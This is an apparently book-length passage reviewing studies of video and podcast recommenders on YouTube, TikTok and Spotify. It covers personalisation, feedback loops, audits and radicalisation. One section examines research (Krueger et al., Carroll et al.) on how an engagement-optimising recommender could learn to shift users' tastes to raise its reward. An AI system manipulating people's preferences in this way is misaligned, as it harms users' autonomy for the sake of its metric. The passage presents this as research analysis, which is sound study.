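The Spotify experiment by Holtz and colleagues made a much bigger change. It covered 852,937 paying subscribers in seventeen countries who had never listened to a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in April and May 2019, they all saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. The control group saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country. The other group saw podcasts picked by a neural network using each subscriber's music history and demographic details.

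Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed per person by 28.9%. Almost all of the increase came from people who would otherwise have listened to none. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer.

Among people who listened to at least one podcast, diversity within each person's listening was 11.5% lower in the personalised group, while diversity across listeners was 6% higher (0.753 versus 0.710). The personalised group's listening was also spread over more podcasts, with a Gini coefficient for the top 1,000 of 0.642 versus 0.692. This is the same pattern as in the five-viewer example, though much weaker.

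The fall in individual diversity is the hardest of these results to interpret. Personalisation increased the number of listeners by 36%, so the two groups of listeners contained different kinds of people. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either system, and again found that diversity fell. That estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between people who listened only because of personalisation and everyone else.

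Another difficulty is that podcast makers choose their own category labels, and Holtz and colleagues split each stream evenly among a podcast's labels. Somebody who plays one podcast labelled comedy, educational, family and stories gets a diversity score of 1.39, while somebody who plays three podcasts labelled only comedy gets 0. The people drawn in by personalisation streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each, so the labels on a single podcast could affect their scores a great deal. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall in diversity comes from podcasts with fewer labels. Spotify also hid the row once a person had played or followed any podcast, so the experiment mostly tested the choice of a first podcast.

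Personalisation also affected listening outside the home page. Streams that began elsewhere in the app, such as search, rose by 10.5%, and the diversity of each person's listening there fell by 3.3%. After the experiment ended, the differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. Holtz and colleagues conclude that people go back to their usual listening once the personalised suggestions stop. But two weeks of suggestions for a new kind of content may not be enough to form a habit, and people who have had personalised feeds for years may respond differently.

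### Where YouTube's suggestions led in 2018

The best-known evidence about popularity on YouTube is now eight years old. Smith, Toor and van Kessel (2018) ran 174,117 "random walks" through YouTube's recommendations that summer for a Pew Research Center report, *Many Turn to YouTube for Children’s Content, News, How-To Lessons*. For each walk, a program picked a video from one of 14,509 English-language channels with at least 250,000 subscribers, then followed four recommendations in a row, each picked at random from the top five for the current video.

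Videos at the start of the walks averaged 9 minutes 31 seconds, and those at the end averaged nearly 15 minutes. Average views rose from about 8 million at the start to nearly 30 million after one step and more than 40 million by the end. Of all the recommendations encountered during the walks, 64% were for videos with over a million views and only 5% were for videos with fewer than 50,000.

About two-thirds of the rise came in the first step, although the report describes the rise as YouTube steering people towards ever more popular videos. Part of that jump is probably due to where the walks began. Some started from a channel's newest uploads, which had had little time to collect views and averaged fewer than 2 million. The recommendations could come from anywhere on YouTube and included songs that had been collecting views for years. A few enormous videos can also raise the average sharply,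 since one video with a billion views counts as much as a thousand with a million each.

The program took its recommendations from YouTube's API, which returned what an anonymous visitor might see, so the walks can't show what logged-in viewers saw. In the Netflix model, the recommender can't estimate the personal taste of a viewer without a history, so it scores by general appeal and the hit ranks first. On these walks, YouTube could use the current video, but it had nothing comparable to years of Ruth's viewing. If Ruth had been logged in, she might have seen small restoration channels beside the same videos. Real people also don't choose at random from five suggestions, and many begin with videos from much smaller channels.

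The fifty videos that came up most often in Smith and colleagues' walks gained an average of 38.5 million views each between their first and last appearances. One children's cartoon went from about 34,000 views to nearly 30 million. YouTube's recommendations may have caused this growth, but as Smith and colleagues recognized, YouTube may instead have recommended the videos because they were already becoming popular. The same doubt applies to the large share of views held by the core of the music-video network.

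### Removing creators from the recommendations

Video creators also respond to recommendations. Two large experiments removed certain creators' videos, one before the recommender chose videos and the other afterwards. Their results suggest that popular creators do the most to keep people watching.

In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang analyse a test that a short-video platform in Asia ran on 13.6 million viewers in December 2022. They define small creators as those with fewer than a thousand followers, about 99% of the platform's creators. For a third of the viewers, the platform removed a random half of small creators' videos from the pool it could recommend from, and those viewers watched 0.33% more.

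Small creators' videos hold attention less well on average. People watched at least 90% of a small creator's video in 16% of views, compared with 36% for other creators. Removing half of small creators' videos left more room for videos people were more likely to finish.

Hu and colleagues also report that the removal reduced watch time among the most active viewers, who make up about 2% of the audience but do 42% of the watching. The evidence for this is weaker than their summary implies. It shows that active viewers responded differently from everyone else, but not that they watched less. Combining the paper's coefficients gives an estimated loss of about 61 units for active viewers, with a standard error of roughly 42, so the true effect could easily be zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that these viewers value variety, but the number of categories they watched fell by only about 0.06, which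 seems too small a drop to make anyone watch less.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, did the opposite on a platform they call Platform V. They randomly selected 15% of its most popular creators, who made up less than 0.05% of all creators. For eight days in January 2021, the platform stopped recommending these creators to a tenth of its users and kept another tenth as a control group. The researchers had data on about 100,000 users from the two groups.

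The typical creator people watched had about 26% fewer followers. Watch time fell by 1.34%, while people uploaded 2.71% more videos. The extra videos attracted about as many likes, comments and shares as other uploads.

Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra uploads. People who spend less time watching have more time to make videos. They may also be encouraged by seeing creators closer to their own level, since a feed full of stars makes success look out of reach. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both how long people watched and which creators they saw. The sample also included only people who had watched and uploaded something in the previous month. These people account for about 90% of the platform's uploads but only 30% of its watch time, so the loss of viewing could be larger or smaller among people who only watch.

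A second experiment on the Asian platform raised small creators' videos in the rankings for two weeks in spring 2022, giving them 266% more exposure than a control group's. These creators uploaded 5.9% more videos, without a drop in quality, and gained new followers at almost four times the control group's rate. Their exposure rose to 3.7 times its normal level, so they gained only slightly more followers per showing than before. The boost seems to have worked mainly by showing the videos to more people.

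The platform couldn't repeat this for everyone, because viewers have limited time and some of the exposure that the boosted creators gained must have come from others. If the platform boosted all small creators equally, each would gain less, and the viewer-side experiment suggests that total watch time might fall. A platform that wants to keep new creators may still accept that loss. Removing half of the small creators' videos for eleven days shows only how viewers respond in the short run. Some small creators will become popular later, and the 0.33% gain doesn't include what the platform would lose if they gave up.

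Platforms can also collect data on videos with uncertain prospects by showing them to people, which engineers call exploration. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) studied this for three months on a short-video platform with billions of users. Exploration gave new and little-watched videos more exposure, changed the range of videos people could discover, and improved viewers' long-term experience. In *PIE* (2023), a similar approach in another large recommender had no significant effect on how much video people watched or how often they came back, although showing people exploratory videos increased connections between users and creators by 0.55%. Exploration may therefore reduce viewing only slightly, at least when it takes up a small part of the feed.

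### When recommendations concentrate views

Which videos gain depends first on what the recommendations replace. In a Spotify experiment by Holtz and colleagues, personalised suggestions replaced a popularity list and spread listening over more podcasts. Similarly, in Netflix's simulations, going back to a popularity list made viewing far more concentrated. But Holtz and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which adding a recommender reduced diversity across users while leaving individual diversity the same or slightly higher. People who find things for themselves may choose quite different items, and a recommender that learns from what is already popular can make their choices more alike. The two experiments also used different algorithms and measured diversity differently, so what the recommendations replaced probably explains only part of the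 difference.

Which videos gain also depends on how much data the recommender has. It can recommend different videos to different people if it has long viewing histories and enough data on less popular videos, but with little of either it recommends mostly popular ones. Viewing can therefore become more concentrated when a service introduces a crude recommender and less concentrated as engineers improve it, which would explain why older and newer studies disagree.

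YouTube probably steers people towards both little-known videos and hits. Ruth's long watch history lets it recommend restoration channels that most people have never heard of, while someone who is logged out is more likely to see the hits that Pew's walks found. PLUM, which describes videos by their content, also spread its recommendations across many more videos than the generator it was compared with.

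A new YouTube video by an unknown creator is in a much weaker position than anything in Netflix's long tail, because most new YouTube videos start with no viewing data. Even in Netflix's much smaller catalogue, the bottom half gained almost nothing. Better targeting is therefore likely to help a restoration channel with a few thousand regular viewers long before it helps one with ten.

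## How watching changes what is recommended next

To match a small restoration channel with people like Ruth, YouTube has to estimate what they enjoy, which it does mostly from what they watch. When Ruth lingers on a video, the recommender updates its estimate of her interests, and the next list changes. This cycle, which engineers call a feedback loop, continues as she chooses from the new list. Her choices update the estimate again, even though the earlier estimate limited what she could choose.

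A loop can exaggerate a mild preference. As an invented example, take a crude feed that offers only restoration clips and Spanish lessons, starting with half of each. Ruth watches 60% of the restoration clips it shows her and 40% of the lessons, and those rates never change. After each batch, the feed sets the next mix to match the mix of clips she watched:

next ratio of restoration clips to lessons = current ratio × (0.6/0.4)

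| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration clips in the feed | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 98% |

By the eleventh batch, Ruth appears to care about almost nothing but restoration, though her tastes haven't changed. This happens because the feed counts the clips she watched without dividing by the number it showed her. Dividing would recover the 60% and 40%, but only while the feed keeps showing her some lessons. When 98% of the clips are restoration, a batch of 50 contains about one lesson, so the feed would be slow to detect it if Ruth became keener on Spanish. This is one reason real recommenders explore, deliberately showing people some videos that don't fit their history.

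### What a new account sees

YouTube has no watch history on which to base recommendations for a new viewer. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, the homepage stayed empty until an account had watched at least one video, so the researchers made every account watch a sports clip first. *Empire Amplifier*, which gathered its search terms in May 2023, still recorded homepage recommendations for new viewers. Its researchers opened the homepage 232 times in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, and 232 times in the village of Kochkor, using a new automated account each time, and noted the first six videos.

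The researchers did this because Kyrgyz parents had told them that YouTube was teaching their children to speak Russian. On earlier visits to families in Bishkek, they had seen children watch 74 videos, 70 of them in Russian. Only 0.06% of people in the region around Kochkor are native Russian speakers, compared with 23.2% in Bishkek. The village and Bishkek got similar results, although a recommender that followed local habits would have offered the village far more videos in Kyrgyz.

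Accounts that watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons, as a child might, tended to see fewer Kyrgyz videos while browsing than accounts that had watched nothing. YouTube may have responded to the interest in cartoons but not to their language. Children who watch Kyrgyz cartoons probably watch Russian ones as well, and a system that recommends videos watched by the same people would link the two. A shortage of Kyrgyz cartoons could produce the same pattern. Sharing a device between generations significantly reduced the proportion of Russian recommendations, which suggests that adults' viewing indicated a language preference that the cartoons had not.

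YouTube may also learn from what people do on other sites. Google's trackers are on 72% of websites, according to a figure cited in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, and Google's privacy policy says it can use this activity to personalise its services. After the sports clip, the automated accounts visited 20 news articles, spent up to a minute on each, and returned to YouTube's homepage. The researchers ran the test in Chrome, which allows the trackers by default, and in Brave, which blocks them.

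The preliminary results cover 100 accounts and about 51,000 recommendations. In Chrome, the recommended videos became slightly more similar to claims that fact-checkers had rated false, by 0.0134 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. There was no such increase in Brave. The researchers give no margin of error, and a video debunking a false claim would also score as similar to it. The test therefore suggests that reading news elsewhere may shift the homepage towards the same subjects, but not that it brings more misinformation.

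### Which signals move a TikTok feed

TikTok's feedback loop is much faster, because people watch hundreds of clips a day and the app records how long they stay on each. European law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and 347 TikTok users donated theirs to researchers. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues analysed the first 1,000 videos shown to 220 of these users. They labelled a video "exploitation" if it resembled something in the user's history, for instance by sharing a hashtag with one of the last 50 clips the user had liked. They labelled the rest "exploration".

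A little over half of the videos counted as exploitation. Some matches are accidental because many unrelated clips share hashtags, and about 20% of videos still matched when the researchers shuffled them between users. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that TikTok was drawing on known interests in 30% to 50% of its recommendations. The proportion levelled off after about 100 videos, but part of the early rise is due to the method, since someone's tenth video has only nine earlier ones to match.

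To find out which signals matter, they compared the 40 users with the most personalised feeds and the 40 with the least:

| | Most personalised | Least personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Videos from creators the user followed | 30% | 2% |
| Videos the user liked | 14% | 3% |
| Average proportion of each video watched | 93% | 84% |
| Videos skipped within a second | 11% | 9% |

Following and liking look much more important than watching, but the comparison is partly circular. A video counts as personalised if it resembles one that the user liked, so a user who likes many videos will have more "personalised" recommendations even if TikTok ignores likes.

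Automated accounts avoid this problem, because researchers can make two accounts that differ in a single habit. Boeker and Urman did this in a 2022 audit and found that following a creator had the strongest effect. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat that work and parts of the data-donation study for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), which took them about nine person-months. Boeker and Urman's published code was incomplete, the link to Vombatkere's code didn't work, and TikTok kept changing the layout of its pages. Mosnar and colleagues also found that in some earlier tests, accounts had watched videos matching their assigned interests for less time than other videos.

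Their new results reversed the order, with watching as the strongest signal. Playing clips of interest four times clearly brought more matching clips, while playing them twice had only a slightly larger effect than playing them once. Liking seemed to reduce the share of matching clips at first, then raised it sharply late in the test.

However, when Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok, the viewing records were almost complete but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same happened to ordinary accounts used only through the website. TikTok's recommender may therefore never have received the likes, in which case something else caused the late rise, possibly chance. Chance differences were large, with the similarity between two feeds ranging from 2% to 28% among control accounts that all behaved the same way, and most tests used a single pair of accounts.

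The results also depended on the measure used. On a strict measure of shared hashtags, feeds in different countries had about a tenth as much in common as feeds within the United States. On a looser measure, the overlap was about 65% between feeds in different countries and 80–90% between feeds within the United States.

After this replication, no ranking of TikTok's signals deserves much confidence, including the new one. Exact percentages from any single audit are doubtful because they depend on the date, the interface and the definition of a match. Comparisons between accounts run side by side are more trustworthy, especially when the differences are large. The finding that watching alone can steer a feed also holds up fairly well, since it appears in audits from different years and, as described below, on YouTube Shorts.

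### What happens after a like

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) examines what TikTok showed people immediately after they liked a video. The researchers collected viewing histories from 100 users and described 2.65 million videos using a model that processes images and sound, rather than relying on hashtags. They could then measure the distance between any two videos. Two gaming videos, for example, were 28 units apart, while a gaming video and a concert video were about 58 units apart.

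Across some 83,000 likes, the ten videos after a like were on average 4.6 units further from the liked clip than the ten before it. With 100 videos on each side, the difference shrank to 0.35 units. If a like changed the feed straight away, the videos after it should have been closer to the liked clip. Shares gave much the same result.

Masood and colleagues present this as evidence against the popular belief that a like immediately reshapes the feed. It is good evidence that people don't get a sudden run of similar clips after a like, but it doesn't show that likes have no effect. People may tend to like a video in the middle of a run on the same subject, and the end of that run could hide the like's effect. A better comparison would be with people who saw the same run and didn't like the video. TikTok's website also loads videos in batches of 5 to 11, so it had probably chosen several of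 the next ten before the user liked anything.

The same histories show how much a feed varies. Masood and colleagues sorted the videos into 100 groups by content. On a given day, people spent about half their time on their top five groups, but about four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, the top five accounted for only about a fifth of viewing time. A single day's viewing therefore makes the feed look much narrower than it was. Some of the turnover must be chance, since a few long videos can push a group into one day's top five.

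Over the months, the videos people saw became less popular, as measured by likes, while time spent on TikTok rose. This may be because the recommender got better at finding niche clips, though new users may also watch more because they have formed a habit.

### Interests that grow and interests that vanish

YouTube Shorts adjusts its recommendations to viewing time even within one sitting. In *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) started from 1,000 clips on each of four subjects and had an automated browser, not logged in, scroll through 50 recommendations from each clip. In one version, the browser watched every clip for three seconds. In the other, a language model read each title, and the browser watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds depending on how relevant the title was. The same model scored relevance from 0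 to 2. The averages below are the study's totals divided by 50.

| Subject | Three seconds for every clip | Longer for relevant clips |
|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| China in general | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| South China Sea dispute | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Watching longer roughly doubled the feed's relevance to Russia and more than doubled it for China, but made little difference for the two specific conflicts. Dagtas and colleagues describe the result as a "rapid narrowing of content diversity", but even the highest average relevance score is 0.32 out of 2, so most of what YouTube recommended still had little to do with the subject. A simple explanation for the gap between broad and narrow subjects is that many more clips count as relevant to China than to one maritime dispute, so YouTube has more to offer and is more likely to recommend one by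 chance.

*A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) has a similar problem. Cakmak and Agarwal compared still images from 500 clips about the South China Sea, 500 clips on general subjects, and the ten recommendations that followed each. The recommendations moved further from the South China Sea clips than from the general ones, which they see as a possible sign of bias or filtering. But if YouTube shows a broad mix to everyone without a watch history, recommendations will always seem to drift further from a narrow starting subject than from a broad one.

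The longest of these tests followed TikTok feeds for 15 days. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 automated accounts, most of them in September 2025. Each account had an assigned interest in flat-earth theories, vaccines, climate change or US politics, and all but four took a particular side. A language model examined each video's description and soundtrack to check whether it matched the account's assignment. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two. For comparison, most accounts also treated cooking videos as a match.

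The first 32 accounts began by searching for and watching 25 cooking videos and 25 on their assigned subject. Videos on these two subjects soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the assigned subject three days into the test barely changed this.

The next 32 accounts began with their assigned subject alone and responded to cooking only when TikTok happened to offer it. Eight accounts followed each subject:

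| Subject | Videos on the subject over 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | Grew to 60–80% of the feed and stayed high |
| Flat earth | 735 | Grew at first, then cooking overtook it after five days |
| Vaccines | 126 | A few at first, then mostly cooking |
| Climate change | 6 | Almost none |

From the first day to the last, the scripts would have watched every video about vaccines or climate change to the end, but TikTok showed them so few that they rarely could. Meanwhile, each cooking video gave TikTok another reason to recommend cooking. Ruth's Spanish lessons disappeared from the crude feed in the same way. The next section covers how fast YouTube stops recommending videos about an old political interest.

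TikTok may also restrict subjects that attract misinformation. Pecher and colleagues point out that the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics are about equally popular, so a lack of videos can't be the whole reason. But hashtag totals build up over years, so they may be a poor measure of how many new vaccine videos TikTok had to recommend that month.

A last group of four accounts watched both sides of US politics. TikTok showed them mostly videos critical of the right, and the imbalance grew slightly over nine days in January 2026. With so few accounts and so short a period, that month's news could explain it.

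### The reminders that kept people awake

In these audits, scripts stood in for viewers. A field experiment in China tested the loop on real people, and its result surprised the platform that ran it. One of the country's largest short-video apps asked 28 celebrities to record clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time for bed. Between 29 April and 6 May 2022, the app gave these clips a small bonus in its ranking for a randomly chosen 10% of users:

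score = usual score + bonus, if the time is between 1 and 5 a.m. and the user has not yet had a reminder

The bonus stopped once a reminder had appeared in the user's feed. A typical user gets about 400 recommendations a day, so the campaign changed at most one in 400 of a single day's recommendations, and far fewer over the whole week. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* compares 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group:

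| Outcome during the campaign | Change |
|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% |
| Total use of the app | +2.18% |
| Time spent playing videos | +2.71% |
| Time spent on live streams | No detectable change |

For someone who uses the app for the typical 1.8 hours a day, a 2.18% increase is a little over two minutes. But only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, and 2.3% of the control group also received one through the ordinary ranking. If the whole effect came from the extra 16% of the treatment group who received a reminder, their total use rose by 13.5% and their late-night use by 93%.

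The effect is hard to dismiss because people were assigned to the two groups at random. The groups had behaved alike beforehand, and people who never opened the app at night showed no change. The published standard errors don't appear to account for the similarity between one person's eight days. But even with the largest correction for this, multiplying the errors by √8, the rise in total use would still be more than four standard errors above zero.

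The effects also outlasted the bonus. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

The researchers' explanation is that the reminders retrained the recommender. The app had been showing some people too little celebrity content to gather much evidence that they liked it, so it kept showing them little. The bonus put a celebrity in front of them and they responded. The recommender then updated its estimate of their tastes and went on recommending similar videos. In their view, the reminders to go to bed served as exploration, because they tested content the recommender had rarely shown these people.

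Changes in the feed support this. Over the next eight weeks, games made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the treatment group than in the control group, and anime a 2.5% larger share. The shares for books and cars were 2.4% and 1.8% smaller. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans already saw a lot of. People also became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category. If the clips had simply advertised celebrities, that increase should have been concentrated in celebrity-related videos.

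Nobody observed the retraining itself, however, and a change in viewing hours could also explain the different recommendations. Staying up late for a week can become a habit, and the recommender uses the time of day. If the app shows more games and anime at 2 a.m., and fewer videos about books and cars, people who had started watching later would get a different mix even if the recommender had learned nothing new about them. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6%, which is also odd.

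The researchers expected the largest shift towards celebrity videos among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of them. The estimates are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence because the largest difference is only 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.02. The platform could have tested the explanation directly by keeping responses to the reminders out of the training data for half the recipients.

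Whichever explanation is right, a test that ended with the campaign would have missed weeks of extra late-night use. Some of the effect may have reached the control group, because the same recommender learns from users in both groups. If so, the true effect was larger than the measured one.

### Could a recommender learn to change tastes?

If the researchers are right, the reminders revealed tastes that people already had. A recommender rewarded for long-term engagement might also increase it by giving people new tastes.

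The formal argument adds one thing to the reinforcement learning described earlier, which is that today's video can alter tomorrow's taste:

engagement today = r(taste today, video today)

taste tomorrow = f(taste today, video today)

A short-sighted recommender picks the video with the highest immediate engagement, r, while a far-sighted one maximises total engagement over time, with future engagement discounted by γ. The far-sighted recommender may therefore pick a video that brings less engagement now if it moves the viewer towards a taste that brings more later.

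Suppose a viewer watches 10 minutes per visit if the recommender offers her documentaries. If it offers celebrity gossip instead, she watches 6 minutes on each of the first three visits, then develops a taste for it and watches 15 minutes on every later visit.

documentaries: 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10/(1 − γ)

gossip: 6(1 + γ + γ²) + 15(γ³ + γ⁴ + …) = (6 + 9γ³)/(1 − γ)

Gossip is worth more than documentaries when 6 + 9γ³ is greater than 10, or when γ is above about 0.76. With γ at 0.7, documentaries are worth 33 minutes and gossip 30. With γ at 0.9, documentaries are worth 100 minutes and gossip 126. The recommender can choose gossip without any concept of manipulation, and the equations would be the same if the acquired taste were for Spanish lessons.

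Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that training a recommender only to predict the next click doesn't always make it safe. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the people or data it will later face. They built a test from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. In their version, the learner plays against its own past choices. One action gives a larger reward now but lowers the next one, so a learner that cares only about the present should always take it.

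Krueger and colleagues found that some learners trained only to do well at the next step still acted in ways that made later steps easier, especially under population-based training. This method runs several copies of a system and periodically replaces the worst performers with altered copies of the best, which favours copies whose earlier actions helped them later. In a simulated recommender, this selection improved the predictions partly by changing which users came back and what interested them. In a test based on the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers countered the effect by rotating the learners between environments, so that none benefited from the changes it had caused.

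In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes adapt to what they expect the system to offer. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement moved these users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. The researchers then trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict, before a new recommender was used, how it would shift people's tastes. They also penalised recommenders for causing shifts outside a range they defined as safe, such as the shifts expected without the recommender's influence. The penalised recommenders avoided manipulating users' tastes and still produced engagement.

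These simulations show that the incentive can exist, but their designers chose how tastes respond to videos. For the same thing to happen on YouTube, recommendations would have to change tastes fairly predictably, and some of the new tastes would have to lead to more viewing than the old ones. The system would also have to recommend the initially less rewarding videos often enough to produce data showing that they increase viewing in the long run, and training would have to attribute that viewing to them even when it came much later.

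The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Google's published reinforcement learning for YouTube counts later rewards, but a system that looks ahead over one session is not rewarded for shaping a taste that takes months to form. Product testing may cover longer periods. Netflix tracked the effects of improvements to its recommender for 60 days, and Wang and colleagues at Google ran their test for more than 30 days and counted active users. If a company keeps whichever version brings people back most, it selects among systems much as population-based training does. Each version usually keeps the same users throughout a test, so it benefits from any change it makes in their tastes.

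No published field study appears to show a recommender learning to change people's tastes. The sleep-reminder experiment comes closest. It found a lasting change in both the feed and people's behaviour, but the researchers inferred tastes only from viewing. Other experiments suggest that tastes don't shift so easily. In the background-news experiment on YouTube, people watched much less news once the hidden videos stopped, although YouTube kept recommending it. On Spotify, most of the differences between the groups shrank quickly once the personalised podcast suggestions ended. Both experiments lasted only weeks, and neither used a recommender trained to change anyone's tastes.

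A proper test would randomly assign people to a short-sighted or a far-sighted recommender for several months, then show everyone the same videos. If the two groups chose differently, the recommenders would have changed what people like as well as what they were offered. The researchers would also need to know what people had wanted at the start, since a new taste could be one they had hoped to acquire.

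## Whether recommendations lead viewers towards extreme or misleading videos

People worry most about recommendations changing viewers' tastes when the subject is politics. In a 2018 New York Times article that researchers still quote, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Critics describe a "rabbit hole" in which someone watches an ordinary political video, YouTube suggests a slightly more extreme one, and after enough suggestions the person is watching white nationalists or conspiracy theorists.

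Stated precisely, the claim compares two versions of the same person's viewing:

effect after t videos = extremity with recommendations − extremity without them

If YouTube creates rabbit holes, this difference is above zero and grows with t, either over one session or over months. Researchers often find a weaker pattern. Recommendations can match a viewer's politics without becoming more extreme. A viewer's choices can also become more extreme because of a friend or an election, while the recommendations only reflect those choices.

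Studies also need a way to measure how extreme a video is. Some researchers place videos on a left–right scale, while others use lists of channels that experts consider extremist or conspiratorial. A party's campaign channel can sit at the far end of the scale without appearing on any list, and a flat-earth channel may be listed as conspiratorial but have no political position to place on the scale.

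### The dispute of 2019

Two studies from 2019 seemed to contradict each other. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary media channels with three political groups, using more than 72 million comments from 349 channels. The "intellectual dark web" consists of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" are right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists but entertain some of the same ideas. The "alt-right" promote ideas such as a white ethnostate. Viewing histories are private, so the researchers used comments to track people moving between groups.

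In 2018, about 40% of the people commenting on alt-right channels had earlier commented only on the two milder groups, the alt-lite and the intellectual dark web. No more than 6% had come from the media channels. But of the people who commented only on alt-lite channels in 2017, about 12% went on to comment on alt-right ones, as did about 6% of those who commented only on intellectual dark web channels.

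Comments are an imperfect record of viewing. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, point out that a Jordan Peterson video with 4.7 million views had only about ten thousand comments, and that people also comment on videos they dislike. The second objection is weaker for the study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who checked 900 comments from the three groups and found only five that criticised the video. But a comment doesn't show how the person found the video, so the migration could have happened with or without recommendations.

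Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined the recommendations themselves by simulating viewers who clicked through them at random. At the time, YouTube recommended channels as well as videos. A simulated viewer who started from an alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. With video recommendations, the rate was about once in 2,000 attempts, even though the simulation ignored the many recommendations that led to channels outside the study. The researchers say that their data don't support bold claims about the algorithm.

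Ledwich and Zaitsev classified 816 political channels into groups and estimated how often YouTube recommended each group to viewers of the others. On balance, recommendations directed viewers towards large news organisations. For example, YouTube recommended mainstream partisan right-wing channels to viewers of conspiracy channels an estimated 5.5 million more times than it recommended conspiracy channels to viewers of those right-wing channels. They conclude that YouTube actively discourages people from visiting extremist videos.

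Recommendations can lead viewers towards extremist channels even when the net flow is towards mainstream ones. Suppose a million people watch mainstream channels and 0.1% of them get an extremist recommendation, while 10,000 people watch extremist channels and half of them get a mainstream one. The flow is then 5,000 to 1,000 in favour of the mainstream, but the 1,000 mainstream viewers who got an extremist recommendation are still a large number compared with an extremist audience of 10,000.

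The study also recorded what YouTube showed an anonymous visitor. In *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, McCann argues that the study's findings therefore apply only to new users with no viewing history. Ledwich and Zaitsev doubt that logged-in users would see anything drastically different, though they report that recommendations became more specific with each video watched.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Neither used personalised recommendations, and both found that YouTube's video recommendations rarely led to white nationalist channels. The evidence that people moved towards the alt-right comes from the comments, which Ledwich and Zaitsev didn't analyse.

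### What YouTube changed in 2019

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. According to *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022), the company claimed in June 2019 that the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" through recommendations had dropped by 50%. In December it claimed a 70% drop, this time counting only recommendations from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to.

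The second figure leaves out the channels' subscribers, who are the people most likely to watch such videos. Suppose people spend 100 hours on borderline videos. Subscribers watch 60 of those hours and other viewers watch 40, half of which come through recommendations. A 70% cut in those 20 hours would remove only 14 of the 100. YouTube also decides which videos are borderline, so outsiders can't reproduce either figure. Chen and colleagues do cite simulations, run during and after 2019, in which problematic videos became a smaller share of recommendations but could still be reached.

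Both sides of the 2019 dispute relied on recommendations from that year, so neither could show what YouTube had recommended when Tufekci was writing. Nearly all the stronger evidence dates from even later. As Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge, a proper comparison would require recreating the old YouTube, which nobody outside the company can do.

### Accounts trained on one kind of politics

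Later audits gave automated accounts a history of watching political videos before recording their recommendations. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these. Each of its 100,000 accounts watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories. The researchers then recorded each account's homepage and had the account follow a chain of 20 up-next videos.

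They judged each video's politics by the people who shared it on Twitter. If those people followed R well-known accounts on the right and L on the left, the score was:

slant = (R − L)/(R + L)

A video whose sharers followed 30 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones would score 0.5. The "very right" category began at 0.6 and the "very left" category at −0.6.

The homepage reflected the accounts' histories. The first recommended video was very right 65.5% of the time for very-right accounts and very left 58% of the time for very-left accounts. YouTube also showed both groups some videos from the other side.

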